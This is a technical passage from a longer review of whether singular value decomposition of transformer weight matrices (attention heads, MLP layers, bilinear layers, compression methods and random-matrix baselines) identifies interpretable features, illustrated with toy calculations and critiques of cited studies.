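The count can make a decomposition look sparser than it is, because contributions can be negative. If the contributions are 3, 3, −2, −2 and −1, the total is 1, and the first pair alone exceeds it. Yet all five matter, and S is about 0.9. The fall in S is therefore better evidence of sparsity than the small counts.

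A few dominant singular values could also make a decomposition sparse, even if the singular vectors were unrelated to features. To test this, Franco and colleagues randomly rotated both sets of singular vectors while keeping the singular values the same. S then no longer fell during training, so the sparsity depends on the directions of the singular vectors and not just on how unequal the singular values are.

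Rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values is a better control than the random Gaussian matrices that Millidge and Black used for their word lists, but it produces a different matrix and therefore different attention scores. A stricter control would keep the original matrix and split it into 64 terms in another way. Let a be the list of numbers √σₖ(r·uₖ) and b the list of numbers √σₖ(vₖ·s). The score is the dot product a·b. Applying the same rotation to both lists changes the individual terms but not the score. If the original terms were much sparser than the rotated ones, the SVD would be picking out something special about the head's computation.

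### The smallest singular values

In the Pythia heads, the largest contributions to relative attention often came from singular vector pairs with some of the smallest singular values. This result is the most informative about whether a large singular value indicates a feature.

It supports alignment. Each contribution is σₖ(r·uₖ)(vₖ·s), so a pair with a small singular value can contribute the most only if the tokens overlap with its singular vectors much more than with the others. If its singular value is a tenth of the largest, the product of its two overlaps must be more than ten times the top pair's. Arbitrary directions would rarely overlap that much with the tokens on both sides.

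The same result is strong evidence against using the size of singular values to find features. A researcher who examined only the top ten singular pairs of such a head would miss the ones that determine where it attends. The toy model's singular values followed the importance of each pair of features, but the experimenters had built that ranking into the task. A trained head processes many kinds of text, and the directions that matter for one sentence need not be the ones the matrix amplifies most.

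The useful components that Merullo and colleagues found had some of the larger singular values, though not the very largest. They studied OV matrices, which write to the residual stream, while Franco and colleagues studied QK matrices, which compare tokens. The two kinds of matrix may differ in how a component's rank by singular value relates to its function, but a handful of heads is too few to tell.

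### Sparse without matching

Sparse decomposition should occur if singular vectors match features, but it can also occur when they do not. In the earlier example, a head gives equal weight to two pairs of features, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), where x₁ and x₂ are 60° apart, as are y₁ and y₂. Its singular vectors therefore lie along the features' sums and differences, with singular values of 1.5 for the sums and 0.5 for the differences.

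Suppose key tokens y₁ and y₂ have scores of 1.25 and 1.0 for query token x₁. The first singular pair contributes 1.125 to both scores, so it doesn't affect relative attention. The second pair, which has the smaller singular value, adds 0.125 to y₁'s score and subtracts 0.125 from y₂'s, which accounts for the whole difference of 0.25. The decomposition of this difference is as sparse as possible because it has only one nonzero term. Yet neither singular vector matches a feature, and most random rotations would destroy the sparsity here as well.

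The indirect-object task may resemble this example. "Mary" and "John" are both names in similar positions, so anything a head picks up from both drops out of the comparison, including whatever its largest singular values amplify, and only the contrast between the two tokens remains. A singular vector along that contrast would help explain the head, but the model may not use that direction to represent a single property.

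Telling these cases apart would require varying the features separately. In the example, comparing y₁ with an unrelated key token instead of y₂ would make both singular pairs contribute, and the first would then supply 90% of the score. If a singular pair matches a pair of features, its contribution should depend only on those two features. The 128 GPT-2 prompts vary the names and wording, but in nearly all of them the head's task is the same, to distinguish between two names.

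Franco and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine features in language models directly. The heads come from circuits that researchers had already identified, on a task chosen because its solution is simple, so they may be unusually easy to decompose. A random sample of heads, tested on ordinary text, would better show how common the pattern is. Both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M are also tiny by current standards.

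### Dormant pathways

Experiments that change a model's activations along a direction can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed this for activation patching, where an experimenter runs the model on one prompt but replaces part of its activations with values from another. The output can change as expected even if the replaced part does not represent the property that differs between the prompts.

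Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second, which equals x. The first hidden value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant because it is always zero. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

Suppose we patch from an input of 3 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two hidden values. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 3. The patch works perfectly, although the network never uses that direction to carry the signal. The first value differs between the two inputs, and the patch transfers that difference to the second value, which changes the output.

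Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They searched the activations of one MLP layer's 3,072 neurons for a single direction that would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. The output matrix maps at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions to zero, so they don't affect the layer's output. Patching the direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47%, but patching the whole layer slightly increased it. Removing the part of the direction that the output matrix maps to zero should make no difference to a genuine feature, but it eliminated most of the effect.

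| What the experimenters patched | Loss of preference for the correct name | Wrong name predicted | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% | Makelov and colleagues |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% | Makelov and colleagues |
| The same, without the part that has no effect | 13.5% | 0.2% | Makelov and colleagues |
| Direction in the residual stream that most shifts the mover heads' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% | Makelov and colleagues |
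| Singular directions of the inhibition heads | 97.5% | 35% | Merullo and colleagues |

A loss above 100% means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name. Merullo and colleagues answered the objection by pointing to the last row. Their directions had nearly as strong an effect as the direction that Makelov and colleagues derived from the mover heads' attention and consider faithful to the model's computation. Makelov and colleagues also think the residual stream is less prone to the illusion than the inside of an MLP layer.

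The size of an effect cannot settle the question by itself, since the patch in the three-number example worked perfectly. A better reason to trust the singular directions of an OV matrix is that the head adds σ(v·x)u to the residual stream during normal operation. Even if later heads read only part of u, the head writes all of u whenever the component is active, so the pathway is not dormant. Removing the component therefore deletes a term that the model had computed. Something else in the model could normally cancel that term, but the inhibition heads' components changed the mover head's attention in the direction expected from their known role.

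This argument is stronger for removals and patches between real prompts than for large artificial changes. Merullo and colleagues multiplied their directions by factors of up to 100 in either direction when they mapped the space of list positions. At that strength, a direction could affect parts of the model that it never affects on ordinary text. The wedges they found show how the model can behave under such large changes, but the 7 to 14% losses from removing single components better measure what those components normally contribute.

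## Singular vectors of MLP weight matrices

An attention head is linear once its attention weights are fixed, but an MLP layer has a nonlinear function between its input and output matrices. Researchers therefore cannot multiply the two matrices into one, as they do for a head, and must decompose each separately, as Ahmad and colleagues did. MLP matrices also have nearly full rank, so many more features compete for their singular vectors than for a head's. The interpretability company Goodfire (2026) writes that researchers have made little progress in understanding how a network's parameters and nonlinearities compute.

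### Two neurons and a ReLU

Suppose a layer has two inputs, a and b, and two neurons, which receive 2a + b and 2a − b. The input matrix has rows (2, 1) and (2, −1). Its first singular pair links the input direction (1, 0) to the neuron pattern (1, 1), with a singular value of 2.83. The second links (0, 1) to (1, −1), with a singular value of 1.41. (The patterns are not scaled to length 1 here, to keep the numbers simple.)

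Without a nonlinearity, each input direction would produce only its own pattern. A ReLU changes this.

| Input (a, b) | Neurons before ReLU | Neurons after ReLU | Amount of (1, 1) | Amount of (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | (−2, −2) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| (0, 3) | (3, −3) | (3, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
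| (1, 3) | (5, −1) | (5, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

An input along the second direction, whether positive or negative, produces as much of the first pattern as of the second. The output matrix can therefore write its response to the first pattern, (1, 1), even when the input has no component along the first direction. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 3) separately produce 2 and 1.5 of the first pattern, but together they produce 2.5 instead of the 3.5 that addition would give.

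The same happens with thousands of neurons. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, an input along a singular vector v produces the activations σ(u + |u|)/2, where u is the corresponding output singular vector and |u| is its entrywise absolute value. If u's positive and negative entries balance, half of the activations' squared length lies along u and half along |u|. The |u| part is similar for every singular vector, because |u| never has negative entries. If the entries of u follow a bell curve, |u| has a cosine similarity of about 0.80 with the pattern in which all neurons are equally active.

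SVD may still describe part of what the layer does. If a neuron's input follows a normal distribution centred on zero, the best linear approximation accounts for about 73% of the variance in its ReLU output. If the mean is low enough that the neuron is active only 10% of the time, this falls to about 27%. Neurons in trained language models are often inactive on most tokens, so the lower figure is probably more relevant. GPT-2 uses a smoother function than ReLU, but it also suppresses most negative inputs.

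*Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) describes a ReLU layer as dividing its input space into regions, with a different linear map in each. The same neurons are active throughout a region, so the layer acts there as a single matrix plus a constant. Golden's decompositions for individual texts rely on a similar idea. But the singular vectors of a region's matrix describe the layer only in that region, and the next token may fall in another one.

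### The scale of a neuron

Rescaling a neuron's weights can also change the singular vectors of an MLP matrix without changing what the layer computes. In a ReLU layer, doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving all the weights out of it leaves the output the same. In the example, doubling the first neuron's input weights gives a matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, −1), whose input singular vectors are about 19° from the originals.

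Separate query and key matrices have the same problem, but multiplying them into a QK matrix removes it. The matrices of an MLP layer can't be combined this way. GPT-2's smoother activation function doesn't allow exact rescaling, but the gated layers of newer models such as Gemma allow it for one of their two input matrices. Training may still settle on a particular scale, especially with weight decay, which penalises large weights. Singular vectors could then match features, but the match would depend on that scale as well as on the function the layer had learned.

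### Detectors and effectors

Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak are more optimistic. In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, which ICML accepted in 2026, they argue that MLP matrices split naturally into interpretable pieces. They call each term σuvᵀ of the SVD a detector-effector unit, with v as the detector and u as the effector.

They also introduce Subspace Contribution Analysis, which measures how much each unit contributes directly to a prediction. They report that, on GPT-2 models, their method identified the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a second network, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes transcoders as wide, sparsely active approximations of an MLP layer.

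An output matrix adds the sum of the terms σ(v·h)u to the residual stream, where h is the list of neuron activations, so each term has a well-defined direct effect on the logits (leaving aside the final normalisation). However, v is a pattern over neuron activations after the nonlinearity, so it doesn't correspond to one direction in the layer's input. For the input matrix, the detectors are directions in the residual stream, but the effectors are patterns over neurons, which the nonlinearity then mixes. Neither matrix alone therefore gives a unit that both reads one direction from the residual stream and writes another to it.

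Xue and Andrzejak emphasise that their units remain faithful to the original weights, whereas a trained substitute only approximates them. Many other decompositions share this advantage. For any complete set of orthogonal unit vectors q₁, q₂, …, the matrix W equals the sum of the terms (Wqᵢ)qᵢᵀ, though the output vectors Wqᵢ are usually not orthogonal to one another. Randomly rotated detectors would therefore be just as faithful and just as fast to compute, so neither property is evidence that a unit corresponds to a single feature. For such evidence, one would have to show that the SVD's units have more specific effects than rotated ones.

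Neurons might also be a better starting point than orthogonal patterns, since the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) decomposes the activations of MLP neurons to look for features that each combine only a few neurons, without requiring these combinations to be orthogonal.

### Splitting the matrix into blocks

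Manvi and Tajreen, of the company Aquin Labs, tested word lists using blocks of columns, which they intend as an alternative to decomposing the whole matrix. The MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 columns, one per neuron. By default, they divide it into 18 blocks of 512 columns and take the top two singular vectors of each block, which gives 36 output directions. They compare these with the top 36 singular vectors of the whole matrix.

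Manvi and Tajreen's main measure is energy lift. This is the share of the squared length of the layer's output that lies along a direction, averaged over 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text, minus the share for a random direction. In layer 12, the average lift was 0.122 for the block directions, 0.015 for directions from the whole matrix, and 0.018 for directions taken from the largest individual columns. They conclude that a single SVD summarises the matrix poorly and that blocks recover directions with more energy.

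The comparison favours blocks by construction. The energy shares of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1, so 36 of them average at most 1/36, or about 0.028. This limit applies to the singular vectors of the whole matrix, which are orthogonal. Vectors from different blocks need not be orthogonal, and if every block yielded the same high-energy direction, the measure would count its energy each time. Multiplying the average lifts by 36 shows the difference.

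| Layer | Average lift, blocks | Average lift, whole matrix | Sum over 36 directions, blocks | Sum over 36 directions, whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.126 | 0.012 | 454% | 43% |
| 6 | 0.107 | 0.016 | 385% | 58% |
| 12 | 0.122 | 0.015 | 439% | 54% |
| 18 | 0.172 | 0.016 | 619% | 58% |
| 25 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 47% | 47% |

In the first four rows, the block directions must overlap heavily, because their shares add up to several times the total energy. These sums assume the default block width, and Manvi and Tajreen's program also tries others, but orthogonal directions could average 0.122 only if there were eight or fewer. The attention output matrix shows the same pattern. With four blocks and eight directions, orthogonal directions could average at most 0.125. In layer 12, the blocks scored 0.202 and the whole matrix scored 0.090.

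The whole-matrix result looks better when judged by energy, because its top 36 singular vectors span less than 2% of the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream yet contain about half of the energy that layer 12 writes. A fair comparison would measure how much of the output each set of 36 directions can reconstruct together. Manvi and Tajreen test reconstruction using the eight most active block directions for each token, but they compare the result only with random directions. In layer 12, going from one direction per block to 16 raised the score only from 0.482 to 0.485. They attribute the small gain to redundancy, which fits the overlap in the table.

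Blocks of an MLP matrix are also arbitrary. Renumbering the neurons changes neither what the layer computes nor the output singular vectors of the whole matrix, but it changes which neurons are in each block, so the blocks may give different directions. Manvi and Tajreen identify each direction with a rule in the weights, and this rule would depend on the numbering.

They report that all 182 combinations of matrix and layer passed their tests. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the program searches over block sizes and keeps the best trial that passes. Some of the thresholds are also low. In the word-list test, a rank correlation of 0.05 is enough, and the first six layers don't have to pass.

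Gemma's MLP layers are gated, meaning that a second input matrix controls how much of each neuron's signal gets through. Manvi and Tajreen's decomposition failed on the unmodified first input matrix (the "up" matrix). To make it work, they had to either multiply each neuron's weights by its average gate value or include the output matrix, and they also had to loosen their thresholds. This suggests that the nonlinearity matters in practice, although an average gate still ignores how the gate changes from token to token.

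None of these tests shows what a direction means. Manvi and Tajreen state that energy lift is not human meaning, and they do not claim that their directions could replace sparse autoencoder features. A direction could have high energy because many features share it, or because the layer writes roughly the same vector at every token.

### Replacing the nonlinearity with a product

Another option is to build a layer that is easier to decompose. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2025) modifies the gated layers that most current models use. In a gated layer, each neuron k has two input vectors, aₖ and bₖ, and its activation is aₖ·x multiplied by a nonlinear function of bₖ·x. A bilinear layer omits the nonlinear function, so the activation is (aₖ·x)(bₖ·x).

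Let pₖ be the vector that neuron k writes, and choose an output direction u, such as the one that makes an image classifier more likely to answer "5". The layer's output along u is then xᵀQx, where

Q = (u·p₁)a₁b₁ᵀ + (u·p₂)a₂b₂ᵀ + …

Averaging Q with its transpose doesn't change the output and makes the matrix symmetric, so it has orthogonal eigenvectors q₁, q₂, … with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …. The output along u becomes

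λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

This is exact and covers the whole layer, including the output matrix. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change Q, so this avoids the ambiguity of analyzing the MLP matrices separately. Each output direction has its own set of eigenvectors, and different sets need not be orthogonal, so the layer can yield more directions than it has dimensions. If no output direction is known in advance, Pearce and colleagues show that one can be found with an SVD of the layer's weights, arranged as a matrix with one row for each output dimension and one column for each pair of input dimensions.

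They tested the method mainly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Only a few eigenvalues for each digit were large, and the top eigenvectors resembled whole digits or parts of them. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top, and the next two detected the lower part. The top eigenvectors from different training runs had cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9. In an earlier version of the work, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten eigenvectors per digit and lost less than 1% of accuracy.

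In the clearest test, the correct direction was known in advance. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model to output "true" if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. They found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector matched the picture and was enough to perform the task by itself. The large eigenvalue did mark the right direction here, though the task required only one direction.

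Interpretation is harder with several eigenvectors. In the 2024 study, the three images that most strongly activated the first positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. Pearce and colleagues expected a negative eigenvector to cancel this response. If so, the two eigenvectors have to be interpreted together. The eigenvectors also depended on how the model was trained. Training without added noise produced eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image.

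Even a perfect decomposition of the layer may fail to return individual features. Suppose two features lie on perpendicular axes with strengths f₁ and f₂, and the layer outputs their product, so that it responds only when both are present. Because

f₁f₂ = ¼(f₁ + f₂)² − ¼(f₁ − f₂)²

the eigenvectors lie along the sum and the difference of the features, 45° from each. These are the same blends that SVD gives for two overlapping features of equal length, although here the features don't overlap at all. The cause is that the layer combines them.

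Language models probably need many such combinations. In a small language model with bilinear layers, Pearce and colleagues found a circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next token when the current token is a negation such as "not". They used sparse autoencoders to define the layer's input and output features, then calculated from the weights how those features interact. They also report that a few eigenvectors approximate many output features well. These results support analysing a layer through its weights, but the features came from training on activations.

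Pearce and colleagues expected superposition to be a problem in language models. An eigenvector's contribution depends on (q·x)², so it responds equally to inputs in opposite directions along it, and features that rarely occur together can share it. They suggest that if each MNIST image filled only one quarter of the frame, a single eigenvector would probably combine unrelated shapes from all four quarters. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), which applies a related method to language-model activations, reports that the subspaces it recovers are stable even though the individual components are not.

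The method does not apply to GPT-2 or Gemma as they stand, because their MLP layers are not bilinear. In the 2025 study, bilinear layers matched the loss of standard gated layers after the same training time, but did slightly worse when trained on the same amount of data. The 2024 study found that fine-tuning could convert TinyLlama-1.1B into a bilinear model. The eigenvectors would then describe the converted model exactly, but fine-tuning may have changed the features the original model used.

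## What the size of a singular value measures

A singular value σ measures only how much a matrix stretches an input along v. The output along u also depends on the size of the input's component along v. If the inputs have variance s² along v, the outputs have variance σ²s² along u.

If a matrix has singular values 10 and 1, and its inputs have variance 0.01 along v₁ and 4 along v₂, the corresponding output variances are 10² × 0.01 = 1 and 1² × 4 = 4. The direction with the smaller singular value therefore accounts for 80% of the output variance.

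That doesn't make the second direction a better candidate for a feature. The first could belong to a feature that appears on one token in 10,000 with a strength of 10, which gives a variance of about 0.01. When the feature appears, the matrix outputs 100 along u₁ and typically around 2 along u₂. Superposition works best for sparse features, so many features probably have a low variance.

### Weighting the decomposition by the inputs

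People who compress language models face the same problem, because they want to replace W with a smaller matrix W′ without changing what the model does. Keeping the top singular values minimises the error in the weights but, as *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) points out, does not directly minimise the error in the outputs. The compression method SVD-LLM therefore weights W by its inputs before decomposing it.

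Let C be the average of xxᵀ over the inputs x from a sample of text. If the inputs have a mean of zero, C is their covariance matrix. Now choose a matrix S with SSᵀ = C. The average squared error in the output is

average of ‖(W − W′)x‖² = ‖(W − W′)S‖²

where the right side is a sum of squared entries. The best W′ of a given rank therefore comes from the SVD of WS instead of W, a result that *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) states as a theorem. *DipSVD* (2025) works out the cost of each cut. Dropping one component of WS causes an output error equal to its singular value, and dropping several causes an error equal to the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example, S is diagonal with entries 0.1 and 2, so WS has singular values 1 and 2, and the ranking reverses.

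Weighting can also change the directions. If the inputs' components along v₁ and v₂ have a correlation of 0.5 instead of zero, the output singular vectors turn by about 17°. Undoing the weighting gives input directions in the original space, but these are no longer orthogonal, as *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) notes. In this example they are only 20° apart.

The output directions of an input-weighted SVD are orthogonal, even though its input directions need not be. They are the eigenvectors of WCWᵀ, which are the principal components of the layer's output when the inputs have a mean of zero. An input-weighted SVD therefore blends overlapping features on the output side, just as principal component analysis does. It also ranks features partly by how common they are in the sample, so a sample of computer code and a sample of French would give different rankings.

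### The same model written differently

GPT-2 normalises the residual vector before each layer. It subtracts the mean of the 768 coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. One can fold these gains into the next matrix by replacing W with WG, where G is a diagonal matrix of the gains. This changes the matrix's SVD without changing what the model computes.

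Folding gains of 1 and 2 into the earlier matrix with rows (8, 6) and (−3, 4) gives a matrix with rows (8, 12) and (−3, 8). The singular values rise from 10 and 5 to about 15.5 and 6.5, and the new top input singular vector is about 30° from the original one. Part of that difference comes from the change of coordinates, but the two vectors are still 10° apart when expressed in the same coordinates.

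Subtracting the mean during normalisation leaves even more freedom in the weights. The normalised coordinates add up to zero before the gains apply, so adding a constant to every entry in one row of the folded matrix has no effect on the model. A large enough constant would make the top singular value arbitrarily large, with an input direction close to (1, 1, …, 1), along which there is never any input. Weight decay discourages such large constants during training, but it is still best to subtract each row's mean from its entries before decomposing a folded matrix.

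The input-weighted SVD avoids both problems. Folding in the gains changes the matrix and its inputs in opposite ways, so the product WS stays the same. A direction that receives no input contributes nothing to it.

Changing a head's query matrix and compensating in its key matrix can even reverse the order of the query matrix's singular values. In general, such a change replaces W_Q with AW_Q and W_K with (A⁻¹)ᵀW_K, where A is any invertible 64 × 64 matrix. For example, in two dimensions, let W_Q be diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and let W_K be the identity. If A is diagonal with entries 1 and 6, the query matrix's singular values along the two axes change from 3 and 1 to 3 and 6, while those of the QK matrix remain 3 and 1.

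Weighting by the inputs does not help here, because A also changes the query matrix's output. Rotary position encoding restricts A to matrices that commute with the rotations, but A can still rescale each two-dimensional piece separately. Some compression methods avoid the issue by treating the matrices jointly. MoDeGPT, described in *Understanding Calibration and Truncation Error Propagation in Training-Free Low-Rank Compression for LLMs* (2026), compresses each head's query and key matrices together, and its value and output matrices together.

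### Random matrices as a baseline

Whether a singular value counts as large or small depends on what it is compared with. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow compared random matrices with the weight matrices of BERT (an older Google model trained to fill in missing words), Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B.

If a large m × n matrix, with m no greater than n, has independent random entries with mean zero and standard deviation s, nearly all its singular values lie between

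s√n(1 − √(m/n)) and s√n(1 + √(m/n))

The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range in which the singular values of a large random matrix should fall. For BERT's MLP matrices, which are 768 × 3,072 or the reverse, the range is 0.5 to 1.5 times s√n, where s is the standard deviation of the entries and n is the larger dimension. For a square matrix the range starts at zero, and no singular value can be lower than that, so unusually small singular values can stand out only in matrices that are not square.

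Weights start out random, so Staats and colleagues treat departures from this range as signs of learning. They checked whether the singular vectors with values outside the range match directions in the data. For each input singular vector, they computed its cosine similarity with every principal component of the layer's inputs and called the highest value the overlap. The table shows the results for block 10 of two models.

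| Matrix | Pythia-410M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query | outliers at the large end, with high overlap | the same |
| Key and value | outliers at the large end, with high overlap | outliers at both ends, with high overlap |
| Attention output | no clear outliers or overlap | the same |
| MLP input | outliers at both ends, with high overlap | the same |
| MLP output | outliers at both ends, with high overlap | no small outliers, and little overlap |

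BERT's MLP input matrix in block 10 also had outliers at both ends, with overlaps above 0.5. A random direction in 768 dimensions would typically have a best match of only about 0.12, so these overlaps are clearly not due to chance.

The pattern varies with depth and training time. In block 15 of Pythia, the top singular directions of the attention output matrix did overlap with the data, while the bottom directions of the MLP output matrix did not. In block 10, the top singular directions of every matrix had begun to align with the data after 1,000 updates, but the bottom directions of the MLP matrices gained most of their overlap much later.

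An overlap of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the singular vector's squared length outside the matching principal component. The measure also takes the best match among all the components, including those along which the inputs hardly vary. A high overlap therefore doesn't show that the inputs are strong along that singular vector, and a small singular value matters only if they are.

### Removing a tenth of the spectrum

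The removal experiments test this more directly. Staats and colleagues ranked the singular values of each Pythia matrix and divided them into ten equal groups. They then set one group to zero in every matrix of one type, such as the query matrices, and measured how much worse the model predicted text from books.

Removing the largest tenth of the singular values did a lot of damage in every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, removing smaller singular values did steadily less damage. But in the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing any of several groups in the middle. Staats and colleagues suggest that training can reduce a singular value to adjust how much one direction counts relative to others. If training had shrunk these directions simply to eliminate their effect, removing them should have done little harm.

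If one direction has half the singular value of another, deleting it can change the output more only if the average of (v·x)² over the inputs is more than four times as large for that direction. Deleting it could also do more damage because later layers are more sensitive to the change. Some of the damage may have nothing to do with differences between tokens, because (v·x)² includes the mean input. If every token has about the same component along v, deletion removes a constant that later layers depend on. Replacing the component with its average would keep that constant and remove only the information that varies between tokens.

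Another experiment used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. When Staats and colleagues removed the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values and then fine-tuned the model on BoolQ, its accuracy stayed within the variation between five training runs. When they fine-tuned first and removed the smallest tenth afterwards, accuracy fell sharply. The NeurIPS version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten groups after fine-tuning. Removing the largest tenth reduced accuracy almost to the level of guessing.

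Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works largely through the small singular values. But removing directions before fine-tuning gives the model a chance to make up for the damage, and that alone could produce much of the difference from removing them afterwards. The third-place ranking is better evidence because it compares groups removed at the same stage.

### What a departure from randomness shows

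A departure from the random baseline is good evidence that training has changed a matrix, but weak evidence about individual features. The Marchenko–Pastur law concerns only singular values. If a trained matrix kept its singular values but had its singular vectors replaced with random ones, it would depart from the law exactly as much. In many of the matrices, the singular vectors are not random, because they overlap with the principal components of the activations, but those components can themselves be blends of features.

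Agreement with the baseline is even harder to interpret, because a matrix full of features in superposition can have the singular values of pure noise. In the earlier example of 10,000 random features in 768 dimensions, every column of the feature matrix is a feature, yet its singular values cover exactly the range that the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts.

This matters for attention output matrices, which Staats and colleagues describe as having learned relatively little. Merullo and colleagues had found a useful singular component in an inhibition head of Pythia-160M by decomposing that head's OV matrix. Staats and colleagues used a larger Pythia model and decomposed the output matrix of a whole layer, which combines all the heads. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the earlier one, but it would have given researchers little reason to look for such a component.

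Some matrices also have outliers without any training. Each row of an attention matrix records how much one token attends to the others, and its entries add up to 1. The matrix therefore maps the vector (1, 1, …, 1) to itself, so its largest singular value is at least 1. *Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2025) uses random matrix theory to show that a gap separates this singular value from the next. *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* (Hayase, Collins and Karakida) adds that the scores behind an attention matrix are not independent, so the Marchenko–Pastur law is the wrong baseline for its other singular values too. Neither result applies directly to weight matrices, but both show that an outlier can come from how a matrix is built.

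### Why common directions come first

In weight matrices, a small component that many features share can produce a very large singular value. If each of the 10,000 features has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with one common direction and is otherwise random, the squared overlaps with that direction add up to 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, compared with at most about 21 without the shared component. The top singular vector would lie close to the common direction, and a typical feature would be about 84° from it.

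Word frequency can create a shared component of this kind. Each training step moves the unembedding vector of the correct next token towards the final residual vector h, and moves those of all other tokens away from h in proportion to their predicted probability. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly all its updates push its vector away from the current h, and their sum tends to point away from the average h. Rare tokens come to share a component as a result, which would help explain why the first singular vector of a GPT-2 head often has common words at one end and rare ones at the other. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so its layers also receive this component as input.

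A nonzero mean in the input activations has a similar effect on the input-weighted SVD. If the mean is μ, C equals the activations' covariance matrix plus μμᵀ. When the squared length of μ is much larger than the variance along any direction, the top eigenvector of C is nearly parallel to μ. Subtracting the mean first prevents this, but the compression methods generally keep the mean because they have to reproduce the whole output.

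Outlier coordinates are another possible cause. If one of 768 coordinates is typically 20 times as large as each of the others, it accounts for about a third of a vector's squared length. A matrix can produce a large output from such a coordinate with only a small weight, so training may shrink the weights that multiply it. A direction that matters a great deal could then have a small singular value. This may partly explain the small outliers in the MLP input matrices, though Staats and colleagues did not test it.

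More direct evidence comes from outlier tokens. In many language models, a few tokens, usually including the first one in the text, have residual vectors far longer than the rest. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, approximate parts of a model with single matrices and report that the leading input singular vector of these matrices triggers the long vectors. They also find that the first token and later tokens acquire long vectors in different ways. The top direction has a function, but it need not represent anything about the text's meaning. The first singular pair of head 9.6 in GPT-2 small, which mainly picks out the first token, may be a related case.

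Frequency and position could count as features, since a model might represent and use how common a word is or whether it comes first. A top singular vector that matched one of them would then correspond to a feature. But we could infer little from that about the hundreds of directions below it, because these properties stand out by affecting nearly every token or producing unusually long vectors.

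### Evidence from compression

Large singular values do not reliably mark what matters in a model. *Activation-Informed Pareto-Guided Low-Rank Compression for Efficient LLM/VLM* (2025) warns that compressing a model by keeping only the top singular values in each matrix can cause a dramatic loss of performance, because the weights in some layers do not have a few dominant singular values. Activations are more concentrated, so the paper minimises the output error instead. *LACE-SVD* (2026) also weights each matrix by its inputs, but decides how much to compress each layer by estimating how much the model's loss would rise.

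*Zero Sum SVD* argues that output error does not directly capture the effect on the model's loss, and ranks the weighted singular values by their estimated contribution to that loss. *GA-SVD* (2026) accounts for later layers using gradients, which measure how sensitive the loss is to each part of a layer's output. If g is the gradient for a given token, replacing W with W′ changes the loss by roughly g·(W′ − W)x. One can therefore weight W on the output side by the average of ggᵀ, just as S weights it on the input side.

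In the two-direction example, weighting by the inputs gave sizes of 1 and 2. If the loss is three times as sensitive to the first output direction as to the second, the sizes become 3 and 2. The direction with the larger original singular value then ranks first again, so the ranking has changed twice while the matrix has stayed the same.

LASER can improve a model's accuracy without further training by removing the components with small singular values from carefully chosen matrices. It finds those matrices by trying them one after another. *Compress to Impress* (Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues, 2025) builds on LASER by using the gradients of the singular values to identify which matrices to reduce, so only a few need checking. Because the improvements come from selected matrices, they don't show that small singular values are generally harmful. They are also compatible with the damage that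 Staats and colleagues saw when they removed the smallest tenth of the singular values from every MLP matrix of one type.

Compression evidence is also limited for finding features because it measures how much a component affects performance over a whole sample of text. A direction that carries the mean activation therefore scores highly, while a feature that appears on one token in 10,000 scores close to zero. A method could compress a model with almost no loss in overall performance and still discard many of its rare features.

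## Singular vectors of the changes made by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained model on new data. If W is a weight matrix in the base model and W′ is the same matrix after fine-tuning, one can apply SVD to the change ΔW = W′ − W instead of to either matrix. This should be a favourable case for SVD, because a narrow fine-tune may teach the model only one or two new things, and a few new features need not overlap as thousands do.

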